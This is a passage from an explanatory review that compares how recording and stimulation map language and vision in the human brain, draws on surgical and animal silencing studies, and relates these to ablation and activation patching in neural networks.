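The published rates imply an odds ratio of about 2.2 for Sinai and colleagues and 27 for Swift and colleagues. If the two studies differed only in their thresholds, these ratios should be fairly similar. So the task, the matching rule or the choice of patients must have changed how well recording and stimulation agreed.

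### How many active sites are positive?

A surgeon looking at a recording map wants to know how likely an active site is to be positive on stimulation. That probability depends on how common positive sites are, as well as on the map's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose that clinicians test 100 electrode pairs and that 20 are positive. The figure of 20 is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. With Swift and colleagues' rates:

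- 95 percent of the 20 positive pairs are active, which gives 19 true positives and 1 false negative.
- 59 percent of the 80 negative pairs are inactive, which gives about 47 true negatives and 33 false positives.
- In total, 52 pairs are active and 19 of these are positive, or about 37 percent.

The same calculation with the other rates gives the following results.

| Rates taken from | Active pairs | Active pairs that are positive | Inactive pairs | Inactive pairs that are positive |
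|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai and colleagues, naming | 25 | 8 (30%) | 75 | 12 (17%) |
| Arya and colleagues, pooled | 29 | 12 (42%) | 71 | 8 (11%) |
| Swift and colleagues | 52 | 19 (37%) | 48 | 1 (2%) |

In all three cases, fewer than half of the active pairs are positive. The studies differ more on inactive pairs. At Swift and colleagues' rates, an inactive pair is very unlikely to be positive, but at Sinai and colleagues' rates, it is only slightly less likely to be positive than a pair chosen at random. Although Sinai and colleagues suggested using recordings to identify sites that clinicians could give lower priority for stimulation, clinicians who skipped the inactive sites would miss most of the positive ones at the sensitivity they found.

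The result also depends on the assumed 20 percent. In Swift and colleagues' patients, 36 of 697 stimulated electrodes were positive, or about 5 percent. With that proportion, only about 11 percent of active sites would be positive. In two patients for whom Wang and colleagues give detailed results, 21 of 34 stimulated pairs were positive. With that proportion and Swift and colleagues' rates, nearly 80 percent of active sites would be positive. These proportions depend on where surgeons place the electrodes and which ones clinicians choose to stimulate, so a figure from one hospital may not apply at another.

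### Active sites where stimulation changes nothing

An active site that is negative on stimulation may not be needed for the task. It may serve some other purpose: a patient who listens to a story also registers the speaker's voice, mood and accent, none of which a comprehension test requires. Or it may improve performance a little without being essential. Swift and colleagues doubt that many active sites are unnecessary, because they think it unlikely that the brain would spend energy on activity it does not need, but the energy use does not show that this particular task would fail without the activity.

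Another possibility is redundancy. Wang and colleagues suggest that stimulating an active site may have no effect if other sites are equally or more active during the task. A and C in the toy system can each compensate for the other in this way. To detect such a pair, clinicians would have to disrupt both sites at once and check whether the patient could still do the task.

Stimulation may also miss a site because the current is too low to disrupt it or because the examiner overlooks a subtle effect. Swift and colleagues favour a version of this explanation. They propose that stimulation finds the sites where a disturbance causes an obvious failure, and that a "functional penumbra" of cortex involved in finer aspects of language surrounds them. On this view, recording produces a larger map because it detects contributions that a brief bedside test cannot. This would also explain why surgeons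 leave a margin of one to two centimetres around positive sites.

The penumbra could be real, but clustering alone does not establish it. Neighbouring sites often receive similar input, so a site might be active without contributing anything the patient would miss. Belkhir and colleagues found that current slows even correct answers, which suggests a better test. If stimulating the surrounding sites reliably slowed patients or caused errors on harder tasks, those sites would be contributing something that pass-or-fail scoring misses. If it did neither, the sites would more likely be redundant or uninvolved. Another test is whether patients have deficits after surgeons remove such tissue, but in Swift and colleagues' study the surgeons spared every site positive on both maps, and no patient had comprehensive language testing afterwards.

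### Inactive sites where stimulation disrupts the task

When stimulating an inactive site disrupts naming, the most likely explanation is often that the current's effects have spread. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which stimulating the underside of the temporal lobe triggered discharges in the posterior superior temporal gyrus, an area involved in understanding speech, and the patient's language was impaired. In such a case, a recording map could correctly show the stimulated site as inactive.

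Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with five patients. For each stimulated pair, they calculated how strongly it was connected to sites that the task activated. In simplified form:

connection score = (1/*N*) Σ *c*ⱼ*h*ⱼ

Here *h*ⱼ is the rise in high-gamma activity at site *j* during the task, *c*ⱼ is the size of the response at *j* to single pulses at the stimulated pair, and *N* is the number of electrodes. An inactive pair can have a high score if its connections lead to active sites.

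Accuracy rose from 71.8 percent with activity alone to 87.7 percent with the full model, and only 2.6 points of that rise came from focusing on the most informative time windows. The rest seems to support spread, but the full model added *centrality* as well as the connection score. Centrality is high when a site's activity rises and falls together with that of other important sites, and it is calculated entirely from recordings.

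The paper separates the two ingredients for two of its patients. Each had 17 stimulated pairs.

| Information used | Patient 2 | Patient 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in selected time windows | 76.5% | 58.8% |
| Activity and centrality | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Activity, centrality and measured connections (best version) | 82.4% | 88.2% |

In these patients, most of the gain came from centrality. Measured connections added one correct prediction for one patient and none for the other. The results therefore give clearer support to the idea that a site's place in a network matters than to the idea that the current spreads.

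The starting figure of 71.8 percent also overstates how useful activity was, because a model can score well by favouring the more common result. In patient 5, for example, the simplest model classified 16 of 17 pairs as positive and identified none of the negative pairs. That model's average area under the curve was 0.43, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.83 for the full model. Both averages are very uncertain because they come from only five patients.

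Inactive but positive sites can also have more ordinary causes. Clinicians may mark a site as positive only because the other contact in the pair matters. Recording and stimulation may also use different tasks. In Wang and colleagues' study, a pair counted as positive if current disrupted any of the language tasks used during stimulation, but the model for patient 2 used activity recorded during single-word reading. Finally, a recording map shows only changes from a baseline, so a site that is equally active before and during the task will not appear on it, even if the task depends on that site.

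### Seeing faces and movement

Vision allows a more detailed comparison than language. Researchers can record which pictures a site responds to most strongly, then stimulate the site and ask the patient what they see.

*Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* (Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues, 2011) reports agreement between recording and stimulation. Three patients had electrodes over an area known to respond to moving images. When the researchers stimulated it, the patients repeatedly saw motion that was not there. Activity in this area can therefore influence the perception of motion, as its recorded responses would suggest.

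Recording and stimulation agree less often in other visual areas. Murphey and colleagues (2009), in *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, located visual areas with brain scans and confirmed them by recording from the electrodes. Patients almost always noticed stimulation of early visual areas such as the primary visual cortex. They rarely noticed stimulation of later areas such as the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, even though electrodes there recorded clear responses to faces.

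The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* reports that when patients do notice stimulation of a later visual area, the current required is similar to that for early areas. A higher threshold in the later areas is therefore a poor explanation. The review points instead to the complexity of activity in these areas.

*Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, 2014) reports the sharpest contrast between recording and stimulation. Ten patients had electrodes on the fusiform gyrus, the fold that contains the face area, five on the right side and five on the left. During recording, nine of the patients looked at faces and at other images, such as houses or words. Thirteen sites on the right and 12 on the left showed significantly stronger high-gamma activity for faces.

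Clinicians then stimulated the gyrus while each patient looked at a real person in the room. All five patients with electrodes on the right reported changes in the face. One told the examiner, "You just turned into somebody else." Another thought the person looked almost like a cat. Of the five patients with electrodes on the left, four saw effects such as twinkling or coloured lights, one noticed no change, and none reported a distorted face. Sham trials without current did not produce the same distortions.

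To compare the strength of the recorded preference, the researchers calculated

*d*′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to other images) / √(average of the two variances)

Sites where stimulation distorted patients' perception of faces had a higher *d*′ on average than the other sites. But a site's face selectivity did not predict what stimulating it would do. Stimulating strongly face-selective sites on the left had no effect on face perception, while stimulation distorted faces at some sites on the right that were not significantly face-selective in the recordings. Every site where stimulation affected face perception was on the right, so the difference in average *d*′ may partly reflect the hemisphere.

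Rangarajan and colleagues suggest that the left-sided sites may still help people retrieve names, citing earlier studies in which stimulation on the left interfered with naming faces. Their own patients only had to describe what they saw. No patient had electrodes on both sides, so the comparison between hemispheres is also a comparison between different people. It relies on what patients chose to report during a clinical procedure. The division between the hemispheres is not absolute, because at least one left-handed patient has since reported distorted faces during stimulation on the left.

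A distorted face, like an evoked movement, does not prove that the stimulated site is necessary. Testing necessity would require an objective task that patients could fail, such as matching photographs of the same person.

### Networks from recordings and from stimulation

The same comparison is possible for connections between sites. *A Comparison of Evoked and Non-evoked Functional Networks* (Hebbink, van Blooijs and colleagues, 2018) built three networks from ECoG data. Two came from activity recorded without stimulation, and the third came from responses to single stimulation pulses. One of the first two used *cross-correlation*, which links two sites if their signals rise and fall together, allowing for a delay. The other used *Granger causality*, which links site A to site B if the past of A's signal improves a prediction of B's signal beyond what B's own past provides. Despite its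 name, Granger causality is a statistical relation in recorded data, and a third site that drives both A and B can produce it.

The strong links in the cross-correlation network were roughly a subset of the links found by stimulation. The Granger causality network matched the stimulation network less well, although more than half of its links also appeared there. Only stimulation showed a connection between Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two classic language centres in the frontal and temporal lobes.

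A recording can miss a real connection if little is passing along it at the time. In the toy system, someone who watched the units while *x* stayed at 0 would see no relation between A and the output, but switching A on would reveal one. This probably helps explain why the stimulation network was larger, although links in that network can be indirect. A strong correlation appears to be reasonable evidence that one site can influence another, but the lack of a correlation is much weaker evidence that it cannot.

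### Stimulating before or after the peak of activity

Most comparisons measure only whether a site is active at some point during a task. In *Neuromodulation by electrical stimulation timing during picture naming task based on high gamma dynamics*, Kamada, Kapeller and colleagues (2026) tested whether stimulation has more effect at certain moments. Two epilepsy patients first named pictures without stimulation. For each patient, the researchers chose a frontal language site with strong high-gamma activity and noted when that activity peaked. They then stimulated the site for one second, starting at a random time between 300 and 1,100 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

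| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-gamma peak after the picture appeared | 684 ms | 454 ms |
| Errors without current | 17% | 3% |
| Errors when current began before the peak | 92% | 47% |
| Errors when current began after the peak | 37% | 13% |

"Errors" here include hesitations and unusually slow answers. In both patients, stimulation was far more disruptive when the current began before the peak. So a negative result in ordinary mapping could sometimes reflect poor timing, although stimulating for several seconds, as is routine, reduces that risk.

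The result is consistent with the site being needed around the time of its peak activity, but a simpler explanation is that later stimulation had less left to disrupt. Without current, the patients answered after an average of 964 and 752 milliseconds, so some of the later trains must have started when a patient had already chosen the word or begun to speak. Current that began early also continued through and beyond the peak. Kamada and colleagues stimulated only one chosen site in each patient, and routine mapping had already shown that current there impaired language. A stronger test would stimulate two sites in the same patient that have peak activity at different times. If the most disruptive time to stimulate shifted with each site's peak, the timing of recorded activity would help predict when that site is needed.

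## What surgery and silencing experiments add

Even when the two maps agree, a surgeon cannot tell from them whether the patient will lose an ability once the tissue is removed. The most direct way to find out is to compare what surgeons removed with what patients could do afterwards, but Swift and colleagues note that few studies have tested patients for such deficits after surgery. Animal experiments allow a cleaner test because the researcher chooses which tissue to silence.

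### Removing sites that were active in recordings

In *Clinical significance and developmental changes of auditory-language-related gamma activity*, Kojima, Brown and colleagues (2013) studied 77 epilepsy patients aged 4 to 56 who did a naming task with spoken questions. They counted the active sites that surgeons removed from areas of the left hemisphere presumed to contain essential language cortex. Patients who lost more of these sites were more likely to need speech therapy for a language deficit after surgery, with an odds ratio of 6.04 (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 16.15). This odds ratio relates removal to lost function, unlike those from comparisons of the two maps.

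Patients who lose more active sites usually also lose more tissue, which could explain the result. *Auditory language related gamma activity*, an earlier abstract covering 74 patients, reports that the prediction held after the researchers controlled for the extent of surgery or for stimulation results. Recording therefore seems to have provided information about the outcome beyond what stimulation provided.

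The need for speech therapy is a coarse measure. Sonoda, Rothermel and colleagues (2021), in *Naming-related spectral responses predict neuropsychological outcome after epilepsy surgery*, used a standard language test with an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Of their 65 patients, 51 had core language scores from before and after surgery. The average score barely changed, but 14 patients' scores dropped by more than five points.

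For each patient, the researchers identified the removed site in the language-dominant hemisphere with the largest high-gamma response. Each extra percentage point of response at that site was associated with a further loss of 0.09 points, after they adjusted for the amount of tissue removed, the patient's age and other factors. A response 50 percentage points larger would therefore predict an additional loss of about 4.5 points.

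Predicting which patients would decline was harder. A machine-learning model based on the spoken-question task was right for 80 percent of patients, with an area under the curve of 0.65. But 37 of the 51 patients did not decline by more than five points, so predicting "no decline" for everyone would have been right about 73 percent of the time. A second model, based on picture naming, was also right for 73 percent of patients, with an area under the curve of 0.50, no better than chance.

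Sonoda and colleagues say their study clarifies a causal relationship, but surgeons chose what to remove based on each patient's disease and maps, so patients who lost very active tissue may have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not account for.

Genetti Gatfield and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of high gamma electrocorticography and fMRI with electrocortical stimulation*, report that four of their 23 patients had impairments after surgery. In three, surgeons had removed sites that were positive on stimulation, high-gamma recording and functional brain scans. In the fourth, they had removed a site that was positive only on high-gamma recording. The fourth case is consistent with stimulation having missed a site the patient needed, although a single case cannot rule out damage to neighbouring tissue.

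### Deficits despite stimulation mapping

Zhu and colleagues suggest that when patients lose language abilities despite stimulation mapping, clinicians may have chosen unsuitable tasks or misread the results. Surface electrodes also miss cortex inside the brain's grooves, which makes the map too small. Hospitals also differ in how often stimulation must cause errors before they protect a site. A site where it causes errors in half of trials would be protected if the threshold is 25 percent but might be removed if it is 100 percent.

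Removing cortex can also cut the fibres beneath it, so a deficit after surgery does not prove that the map was wrong about the cortex. Binding, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2023) put the rate of substantial language decline after temporal lobe surgery in the language-dominant hemisphere at 30 to 50 percent. They studied how damage to fibre bundles contributed to this decline in 127 patients, some of whom may have lost a connection between two areas that both survived.

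Single-pulse stimulation also points to the importance of connections. *Cortico-cortical evoked potential and language mapping* (Andrade Machado and Meylor, 2024) combined seven studies with 59 patients. Patients were more likely to have a deficit if surgeons removed tissue that had responded to pulses at a language area. Removal of this tissue predicted deficits six months after surgery with a true positive rate of 0.61 and a true negative rate of 0.71. The true positive rate ranged from 0.30 to 0.86, so this method is not yet a reliable guide for an individual patient.

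### The sites that surgeons spare

Surgeons try not to remove sites where current disrupts language. The evidence from surgery therefore comes mainly from sites that were negative on stimulation.

| | Positive on stimulation | Negative on stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the recording | usually spared, so the effect of removal is rarely known | often removed if the disease requires it |
| Inactive in the recording | usually spared, so the effect of removal is rarely known | often removed if the disease requires it |

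This selection makes missed sites easier to detect than false positives. If stimulation misses a site that the patient needs, the surgeon may remove it and a deficit may follow, but the surgeon spares any site that stimulation marks by mistake, so nobody discovers the error. Studies such as Kojima and colleagues' can therefore show that recording adds useful warnings about sites stimulation has cleared, but they reveal little about how often a positive stimulation result is wrong.

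A good outcome is also ambiguous. If a patient speaks normally after surgery, the map may have protected their speech, or they might have spoken normally even if the spared tissue had been removed. Comparing similar patients who had surgery with and without mapping would help separate these explanations. Aron, Jonas and colleagues report in *Language Mapping Using Stereo Electroencephalography* (2021) that nobody has properly made this comparison, although they consider the overall evidence for mapping strong.

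Sonoda and colleagues tried to get around the problem by simulating the removal of each site. Their model predicted a language decline 5.28 times as often for stimulation-positive sites as for the others. For sites where current had stopped patients understanding questions, the ratio was 15.9. But the model used only recorded activity and the site's hemisphere, and it was trained on operations in which surgeons avoided positive sites. Its predictions show only that positive sites had recordings similar to those from tissue whose removal preceded a decline, and the effect of removing positive sites remains unknown.

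### Cortex that patients can often lose

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield recognised decades ago that a positive stimulation site is not always necessary for the function. According to Aron and colleagues, he called cortex *indispensable* if removing it caused a significant, permanent deficit, and *dispensable* if the deficit was mostly minor or reversible. Stimulation could disrupt a function in both kinds of cortex. In the primary motor cortex, stimulation produces deficits that closely match those caused by removal, but the match is less reliable for language.

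The main example of dispensable language cortex is the *basal temporal language area*, on the underside of the temporal lobe, roughly 2 to 9 cm from the lobe's tip. Electrical stimulation there can stop patients from naming a picture or make them say the wrong word, even while they can still match pictures by meaning. Yet many patients can still name things after surgery in this part of the brain.

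Many other patients are worse at naming things after surgery. Reindl, Walther and colleagues (2023), in *Age of epilepsy onset as modulating factor for naming deficit*, tested 141 patients before and six months after surgery on the left side of the brain. After surgery, 43 patients (30 percent) correctly named at least five fewer of the 60 line drawings in the test. *Lesion and lesion network localization of dysnomia after epilepsy surgery* (2025) similarly reports that up to a third of patients decline after temporal lobe surgery.

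Reindl and colleagues then looked for areas whose removal was associated with a decline in naming. They found one in the posterior part of the basal temporal lobe among patients whose epilepsy began at age five or later. The area was larger when they restricted the analysis to patients with later onset, and largest in those whose epilepsy began at 17 or later. They found no such area in patients whose epilepsy began before age five. They suggest that early seizures cause language to develop elsewhere, while the brain can still reorganise easily.

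The early-onset group could lack an area partly because the group was small, with at most about a quarter of the patients. But sample size is a poor explanation for the area's growth as the analysis was restricted to later onset, since each restriction left fewer patients. An earlier study of 311 patients from the same hospital, *Resection of dominant fusiform gyrus is associated with decline of naming function*, also linked naming decline to surgery in this region in patients with later onset. So this region may be necessary for naming in some patients but not in others.

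How often patients appear to tolerate removal also depends on how researchers test them. Reindl and colleagues would count someone who lost four words as unchanged. *A systematic survey of the measures used to identify postoperative changes* found that most studies of language after epilepsy surgery relied on picture naming alone, within two years of the operation, and rarely tested comprehension or spontaneous speech. Having fewer seizures can also improve language. *Impact of anterior callosal disconnection on picture naming* reports that the average naming score of 51 patients had improved one year after frontal lobe surgery. An unchanged score could therefore hide harm from the removal if better seizure control offset it.

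### Strong decision signals in an area monkeys can do without

In animals, researchers can silence an area regardless of what recording or stimulation showed there, which avoids the surgeon's selection problem. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared two areas of the macaque cortex, the middle temporal area (MT) and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Two monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second and then looked at one of two targets to report its direction. MT processes visual motion. Neurons in LIP gradually change their firing as evidence builds up for one answer, so many researchers had proposed that LIP helps form the decision.

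The researchers first measured each neuron's *choice probability*. If a monkey sees the same pattern twice but gives different answers, choice probability is the chance that someone could tell from the neuron's firing alone which answer came from which trial. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cell bodies without blocking fibres that pass through the area.

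| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to the direction of motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, not statistically significant |

Activity in LIP matched the monkeys' choices much more closely than activity in MT did, but silencing MT had the larger effect. The drug had clearly worked in LIP. Electrodes beside the injection showed that neurons had stopped firing, and in a separate task where either target was acceptable, the monkeys less often chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area.

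In terms of the toy system, LIP could be an unused unit, like B, or one with a backup, like A. Katz and colleagues consider both possibilities, that LIP receives feedback about a decision made elsewhere, or that it contributes alongside other areas that make it unnecessary for this task. They looked for signs that other areas were taking over, within and across sessions, and found none. They also put both targets on the same side of the visual field to make the monkeys rely more on one hemisphere, but silencing LIP there still had no clear effect.

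*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* shows how a single recording can mix both kinds of signal. The researchers recorded field potentials in visual areas MT and V4, and compared how well the potentials matched the monkeys' choices before and after silencing nearby neurons. Decision-related signals from distinct sources appeared in different frequency bands.

### The case for compensation

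In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues argue that earlier experiments silenced too little of LIP and missed a brief effect. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and analysed the first 100 trials separately. Two monkeys judged the direction of motion, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

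All four monkeys became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced area. In most sessions the bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from session to session. Two monkeys that had recovered on the decision task still preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of a session, so the recovery was specific to the task.

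Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that in the earlier work, LIP neurons around the silenced area compensated faster. They add that Katz and colleagues used conspicuous moving elements, which may have allowed the monkeys to decide without accumulating evidence. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* also describes silencing experiments by Freedman and colleagues, in which LIP had a causal role in evaluating visual stimuli that monkeys had to categorize, so LIP may matter more in some tasks than in others.

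The two LIP studies disagree less than they first appear to. Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias towards one side, with inconsistent effects on sensitivity and no loss comparable to the one that followed silencing MT. LIP therefore probably influences choices, but monkeys can soon do these tasks well with much of LIP silenced in one hemisphere. The early trials are the better test of necessity as defined at the start, because the rest of the system had changed by the later trials. A test that averages over a whole session, or begins after the brain has adapted, can make an area that normally contributes look unused.

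### When brief disruption does more harm than removal

Silencing can also make an area look more necessary than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. Earlier work had shown that rats could still perform the skill 5 to 10 days after researchers removed their motor cortex.

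Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats severely disrupted the skill, even though the drug reached far less tissue than the earlier surgery had destroyed. One rat that underwent both procedures performed badly on the lowest dose of the drug, but normally ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex.

In five other rats, the researchers activated the motor cortex with light. Pulses as short as 50 milliseconds disrupted the skill, although they caused no visible movement when the rats were resting. This is the closest parallel to stimulation mapping during a task, and the disruption would have wrongly suggested that rats could not perform the skill after losing the motor cortex.

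Songbird experiments helped explain why silencing a brain area can have a different effect from destroying it. In zebra finches, a small area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with muscimol, adult birds produced unstructured sounds like those of young birds learning to sing. Birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang normally when they resumed singing two days later.

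To see what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80 percent of Nif on that side, HVC activity immediately dropped sharply, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during song had recovered by the third. HVC activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif, which suggests that the change was caused by the missing input and not by a general effect of the procedure.

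For example, suppose that a neuron in HVC fires when it receives at least 10 units of input, and that it normally gets 8 from within HVC and 4 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8 and stays silent. If its threshold then falls to 7, it fires again without input from Nif. The numbers are invented, but Otchy and colleagues built a computer model on the same principle. It predicted that songs would at first run slowly and stop early, as the birds' songs did.

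Otchy and colleagues call a circuit *permissive* if a behaviour needs its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it, and *instructive* if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Temporary silencing can disrupt behaviour in either case. Nif appears to be permissive for singing a learned song, and the motor cortex appears to be permissive for performing the lever skill. Both may still be instructive for other behaviours, and rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever skill.

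Stimulating a site for a few seconds during surgery is more like silencing it temporarily than removing it, so some positive language sites could also be permissive. That would be consistent with some patients keeping their naming ability after basal temporal surgery. But nobody has shown this mechanism in human language, and earlier reorganisation or backup from another area could also explain why these patients can still name things.

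### What recovery can and cannot prove

Other neuroscientists accepted the results and mostly agreed that caution was needed. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, said in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that he was not surprised by the difference between temporary and permanent manipulations. He said the brain works on several time scales, and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

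*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover because the missing area was never directly involved, or because another area took over its work. Otchy and colleagues favour the first explanation because the rats and birds each regained their own version of the old skill without practising. This makes relearning unlikely, but it does not rule out compensation that requires no practice.

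A circuit can also remain altered after behaviour recovers. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the originals, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal. Testing only the recovered song would have missed both the long disruption and the lasting change in activity.

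Permanent removal can exaggerate an area's importance too. *A robust role for motor cortex* warns that traditional methods of destroying the motor cortex can damage deeper structures or fibres passing through it. Incomplete silencing can understate an area's importance. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* notes that a spared part of an area can be enough to support some behaviours.

In animals, researchers have tested for backups by removing two areas together. *Methods matter* describes this test on the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements through separate pathways. An animal that permanently loses either area has only temporary difficulty moving its eyes, but an animal that loses both has a lasting deficit. The two areas behave like A and C in the toy system, except that the backup takes time to become fully effective. If researchers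 had removed each area separately and tested the animals only once, long afterward, the results would have suggested that neither area was necessary.

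## Intervening on the components of a neural network

Most interventions on the brain have a rough counterpart in neural networks.

| In a brain | In a neural network | What both can test |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation that disrupts a task | Ablation | Whether the task fails without the component's normal activity |
| Stimulation that evokes a movement or sensation | Steering | Whether activating the component is enough to produce an effect |
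| Single pulses, with recording at other sites | Tracing a change downstream | Which other components this one can influence |
| Surgical removal | Permanent removal, by setting weights to zero | What the system can still do without the component |
| No close counterpart | Activation patching | Whether the component carries the difference between two inputs |

Activation patching has no close clinical counterpart because nobody can insert into a brain the activity it would have had in response to another input. The equivalent experiment would show a patient a picture of a cup while making one site in the brain behave exactly as it does for a picture of a dog.

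The difference between brief disruption and removal, which was marked in Otchy and colleagues' zebra finches, also largely disappears in a network. A trained model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so ablating a component on every run has the same effect as deleting it. Researchers can also delete individual weights. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that testing weights one at a time would take too much computation. Researchers usually train a mask instead, which sets as many weights as possible to zero while preserving performance on the task.

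### Ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher has to choose what to put in place of its activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the effect as

effect = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with *r* in place of *h*)

where *h* is the component's activation, *r* is the replacement, and *M* measures performance, for example how strongly the model prefers the correct word to a wrong one.

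| Method | Replacement *r* |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of *h* over a set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | the value of *h* on another input |

All three methods test necessity, but they remove different things. Suppose a component's activation is 5.1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4.9 when it is singular. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which erases only the difference. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5, which later layers may depend on in every sentence, so performance could collapse even if the model never used this component to tell singular from plural. Hanna and colleagues point out that activations are seldom zero, so a drop in performance after zero ablation may reflect the unnatural value rather than the component's importance. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models'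 answers, suggests zero ablation when no suitable second input is available.

Mean ablation can also insert an unnatural value. For example, an activation that is always close to +1 or −1 can average 0, a value it never takes. Resample ablation uses a value the model has produced on another input, but it tests only for whatever differs between the two inputs.

As a control, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random components of the same size. If that does as much damage, we can learn little about the chosen component from the original result.

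### Patching from one run into another

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. *PatchLens* (2026) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". When researchers study the "Paris" completion, they call the Eiffel Tower prompt *clean* and the Colosseum prompt *corrupted*.

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
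2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation replaced by its value from the clean run.

Researchers often measure the output as a *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word, so here the logit difference is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The patch restores this share of the gap between the two runs:

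share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean run, and calculate how much of the gap is lost:

share lost = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of patching determines what the experiment tests. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

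In a made-up example, the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a gap of 6. A researcher patches two attention heads, P and Q, one at a time.

| | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference after patching into the corrupted run | 2.5 | −1.7 |
| Share restored | 4.5 / 6 = 75% | 0.3 / 6 = 5% |
| Logit difference after patching into the clean run | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Share lost | 0.6 / 6 = 10% | 3.6 / 6 = 60% |

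Head P can restore most of the preference for "Paris" by itself, but removing it has little effect, so it resembles a unit in the toy system max(A, C), where either unit is enough. Head Q restores almost nothing by itself, but the model loses most of the preference without it, so it resembles a unit in min(A, C), where both units must be on. A component like head Q can carry necessary information that has no effect until other components are restored too. An unchanged output after patching into the corrupted run therefore does not show that the relevant information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* treats it as evidence of this.

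Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the disagreement between the two directions as an interaction:

interaction = effect of patching into the clean run − effect of patching into the corrupted run

The interaction is 0.6 − 4.5 = −3.9 for head P and 3.6 − 0.3 = 3.3 for head Q. A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a positive one means it matters more.

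Head P has a real counterpart in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. The model's task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone. The correct answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". One head that copies the correct name had an effect of 2.58 when patched into the corrupted run, but only 0.29 when patched into the clean run. It ranked first among the 144 heads in one direction and twelfth in the other.

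The choice of prompts affects how much the two rankings differ. In a verb agreement task where the corrupted prompt only changed a word from singular to plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. In the name task, with corrupted prompts that contained no repeated name, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Very similar prompts keep the interaction small, but they can also make patching miss components. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, four heads that help detect the repetition fell outside the top 26 in the ranking from patching into the clean run.

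Researchers can use this sensitivity to ask more specific questions. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from an Italian version of the prompt to find components that deal with language, and with activations from "The Louvre is in" to find components that deal with the landmark.

A patch late in the network can restore a behaviour without revealing much about how the model produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine an attention head that copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two and raises the score for "Prize". Putting the neuron's clean value into a corrupted run is enough to restore "Prize", because that value already reflects what every earlier component computed. Putting corrupted values into a clean run shows that the head and both words are also necessary.

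### Tracing effects and estimating them

Ordinary patching can affect everything downstream of the component. *Path patching* changes only the signal that one component sends to another. A researcher can use it to tell whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B also amplifies the signal. Evoked potentials cannot separate these possibilities as cleanly, because the signal may have passed through other areas before reaching a distant site in the brain.

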